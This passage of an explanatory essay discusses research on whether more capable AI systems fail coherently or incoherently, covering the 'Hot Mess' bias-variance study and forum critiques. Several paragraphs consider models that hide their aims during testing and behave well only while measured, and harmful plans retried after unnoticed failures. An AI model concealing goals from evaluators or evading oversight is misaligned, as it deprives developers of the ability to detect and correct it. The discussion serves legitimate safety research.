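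Among living creatures, organizations and machine-learning models alike, the more intelligent the raters judged an entity to be, the less coherent they tended to judge it. At the same level of intelligence, they thought the models far less coherent than living creatures. Sohl-Dickstein also wondered whether organizations might be more coherent than individuals, because their internal decision rules could direct many people towards one goal. If so, he thought, AI developers might do better to build frameworks for many models to work together than to make each model more powerful. Intel's rule for dividing up wafers directed its factories towards one goal in a similar way, but not its laboratories.

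The survey is weak evidence, and Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted coherence differently. At least one rated every organization as more intelligent than every person, because organizations consist of people. Sohl-Dickstein also pointed out that a clever creature may only look incoherent. Perhaps crows are as coherent as sea anemones, but people understand less of what crows do.

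People asked to list organizations also tend to think of successful ones, and an organization that is neither intelligent nor coherent rarely becomes famous. If the list leaves out such organizations, the less intelligent ones that remain will mostly be coherent. Intelligence and coherence would then seem opposed on the list even if they were unrelated among organizations in general.

### Consistent and scattered errors

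In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), including Sohl-Dickstein, used measurements instead of opinions. They gave a language model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The total error is the bias squared plus the variance. They call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

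Suppose the right price for an insurance policy is £10,000, and three agents quote for it repeatedly. In thousands of pounds, their results are:

| Quotes | Average | Bias squared | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 or 12, equally often | 10 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 or 12, equally often | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Variance here is close to what Kahneman and his co-authors call occasion noise. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues split the error in a similar way, using probabilities.

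Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Errors became more scattered as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared different answers to the same question. The answers with longer reasoning were more scattered than those with shorter reasoning, but about equally accurate.

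The results for model size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every difficulty level. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call this last trend noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, as if they learned the right goal before they learned to pursue it consistently.

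Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI systems may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

They also averaged up to 32 answers from the same model. As expected, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. In the insurance example, averaging four quotes would cut the second agent's error from 4 to 1 but leave the first agent's at 4. Averaging the answers of identical copies therefore reduces their scattered errors but not their shared ones. Using models from different developers might help, but Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Averaging is also often impractical when agents act in the world,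 because nobody can undo the first action and try again.

### What the measure leaves out

In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the forum user RobertM (2026) objected that "incoherence" in this sense has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. The measure is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, and a large one has 1 and 2. The large model is more accurate and its answers vary less, yet its error-incoherence is 67 per cent, against 40 per cent for the small one. RobertM also noted that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

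RobertM thought the results on model size mostly supported the opposite conclusion. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on four of five groups of questions and slightly higher error-incoherence on the hardest group.

One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had studied only how consistent errors are across repeated attempts. The researchers have since revised the article's wording. Sohl-Dickstein also replied, apologizing for sloppiness in the blog post but defending the research. He argued that two of the three settings where they varied intelligence showed a clear link with error-incoherence. But those two are his own survey and the bowl-shaped surface. Only the third setting, where the results were mixed, used working language models.

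The measure also misses the kind of incoherence that matters most in the study of firms. The office-hunting managers with circular preferences could give the same answers every day, so their variance would be zero, but a broker could still take their money. A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out the opposite case, in which a player's choices can vary from one game to the next while the player pursues a single goal perfectly, because the best strategy in some games is to choose at random.

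The finding on reasoning length is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a longer argument can make more of the possible answers look reasonable, in which case the scatter would reflect the questions and not a weakness of the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a forum post by a newcomer, speculates instead that instructions from early in a long task lose their influence, which would be a case of limited attention. The post proposes repeating the instruction just before the decision to see whether the error disappears, but reports no results.

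The deepest disagreement is about models that hide their aims during testing. Sohl-Dickstein thinks such a model's behavior would show up as bias, since it would consistently produce an outcome its developers didn't want. RobertM answers that the model would behave well as long as anyone was measuring it. Both may be right, because a test can detect bias only in the situations it includes, and exam questions give a model little reason to reveal a hidden aim.

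A commenter who defended the research argued more modestly that scattered failures count somewhat against the fear that models will become good at pursuing goals before they acquire the right ones, because such models should fail in consistent ways. The commenter still called the evidence "extremely weak" about much more capable systems.

### Powerful without one goal

Even if capable AI systems turn out to be incoherent, they could still be dangerous, as large firms can be. A company can close a town's main employer or flood a market with cheap goods while its departments work against each other. Its research budget may even conflict with its production schedule, as Intel's did.

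Sohl-Dickstein allowed for this in his original post. He suggested that what a system can achieve is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A small firm with a capability of 100 that applies 90 per cent of it coherently would achieve 90, while a large firm with a capability of 1,000 that wastes half of it on internal contradictions would still achieve 500.

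Another commenter on RobertM's post separated two meanings of coherence. Relative coherence is how well a system coordinates its parts compared with how well it could. Absolute coherence is the ability to put many things together at all. The commenter thought Google was probably less coherent in the relative sense than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is far more capable now. Similarly, the airline's departments coordinated badly on fares, but it still ran hundreds of routes. Absolute coherence matters more to someone worried about what a system might do.

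Incoherence offers some protection against plans that need many consistent steps. If a harmful plan has ten steps and a system has a 90 per cent chance of completing each one, the whole plan succeeds 35 per cent of the time. But if failures go unnoticed and the system can start again, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is nearly 99 per cent. The protection is much stronger if the first failure alerts somebody who can stop the system. Sohl-Dickstein thought that incoherent systems would be easier to catch because their faults would be obvious throughout their development, whereas a coherent system with a wrong goal might seem cooperative until it mattered.

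That reasoning applies to a model working alone. A group can average its members' answers, have one agent review another's work and keep a record of what it decided, as firms do. Adding these practices may make a group consistent even when its members are not, so one agent's scattered errors are a poor guide to how a large group with good procedures will behave.

Whether coherence is dangerous depends on the goal the system consistently pursues. The single agents in the bank assignment consistently refused to target vulnerable borrowers, and the team that replaced them did worse. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks whose goals they considered well specified. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing in training, bias could account for most of the error as models improve, because a better model would pursue the wrong thing more reliably.

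Better organization carries the same risk. A review process that reliably catches departures from a group's instructions will catch a harmful shortcut if the instructions forbid it, but if the instructions are harmful, it will also remove the hesitations and mistakes that might have kept the group from carrying them out.
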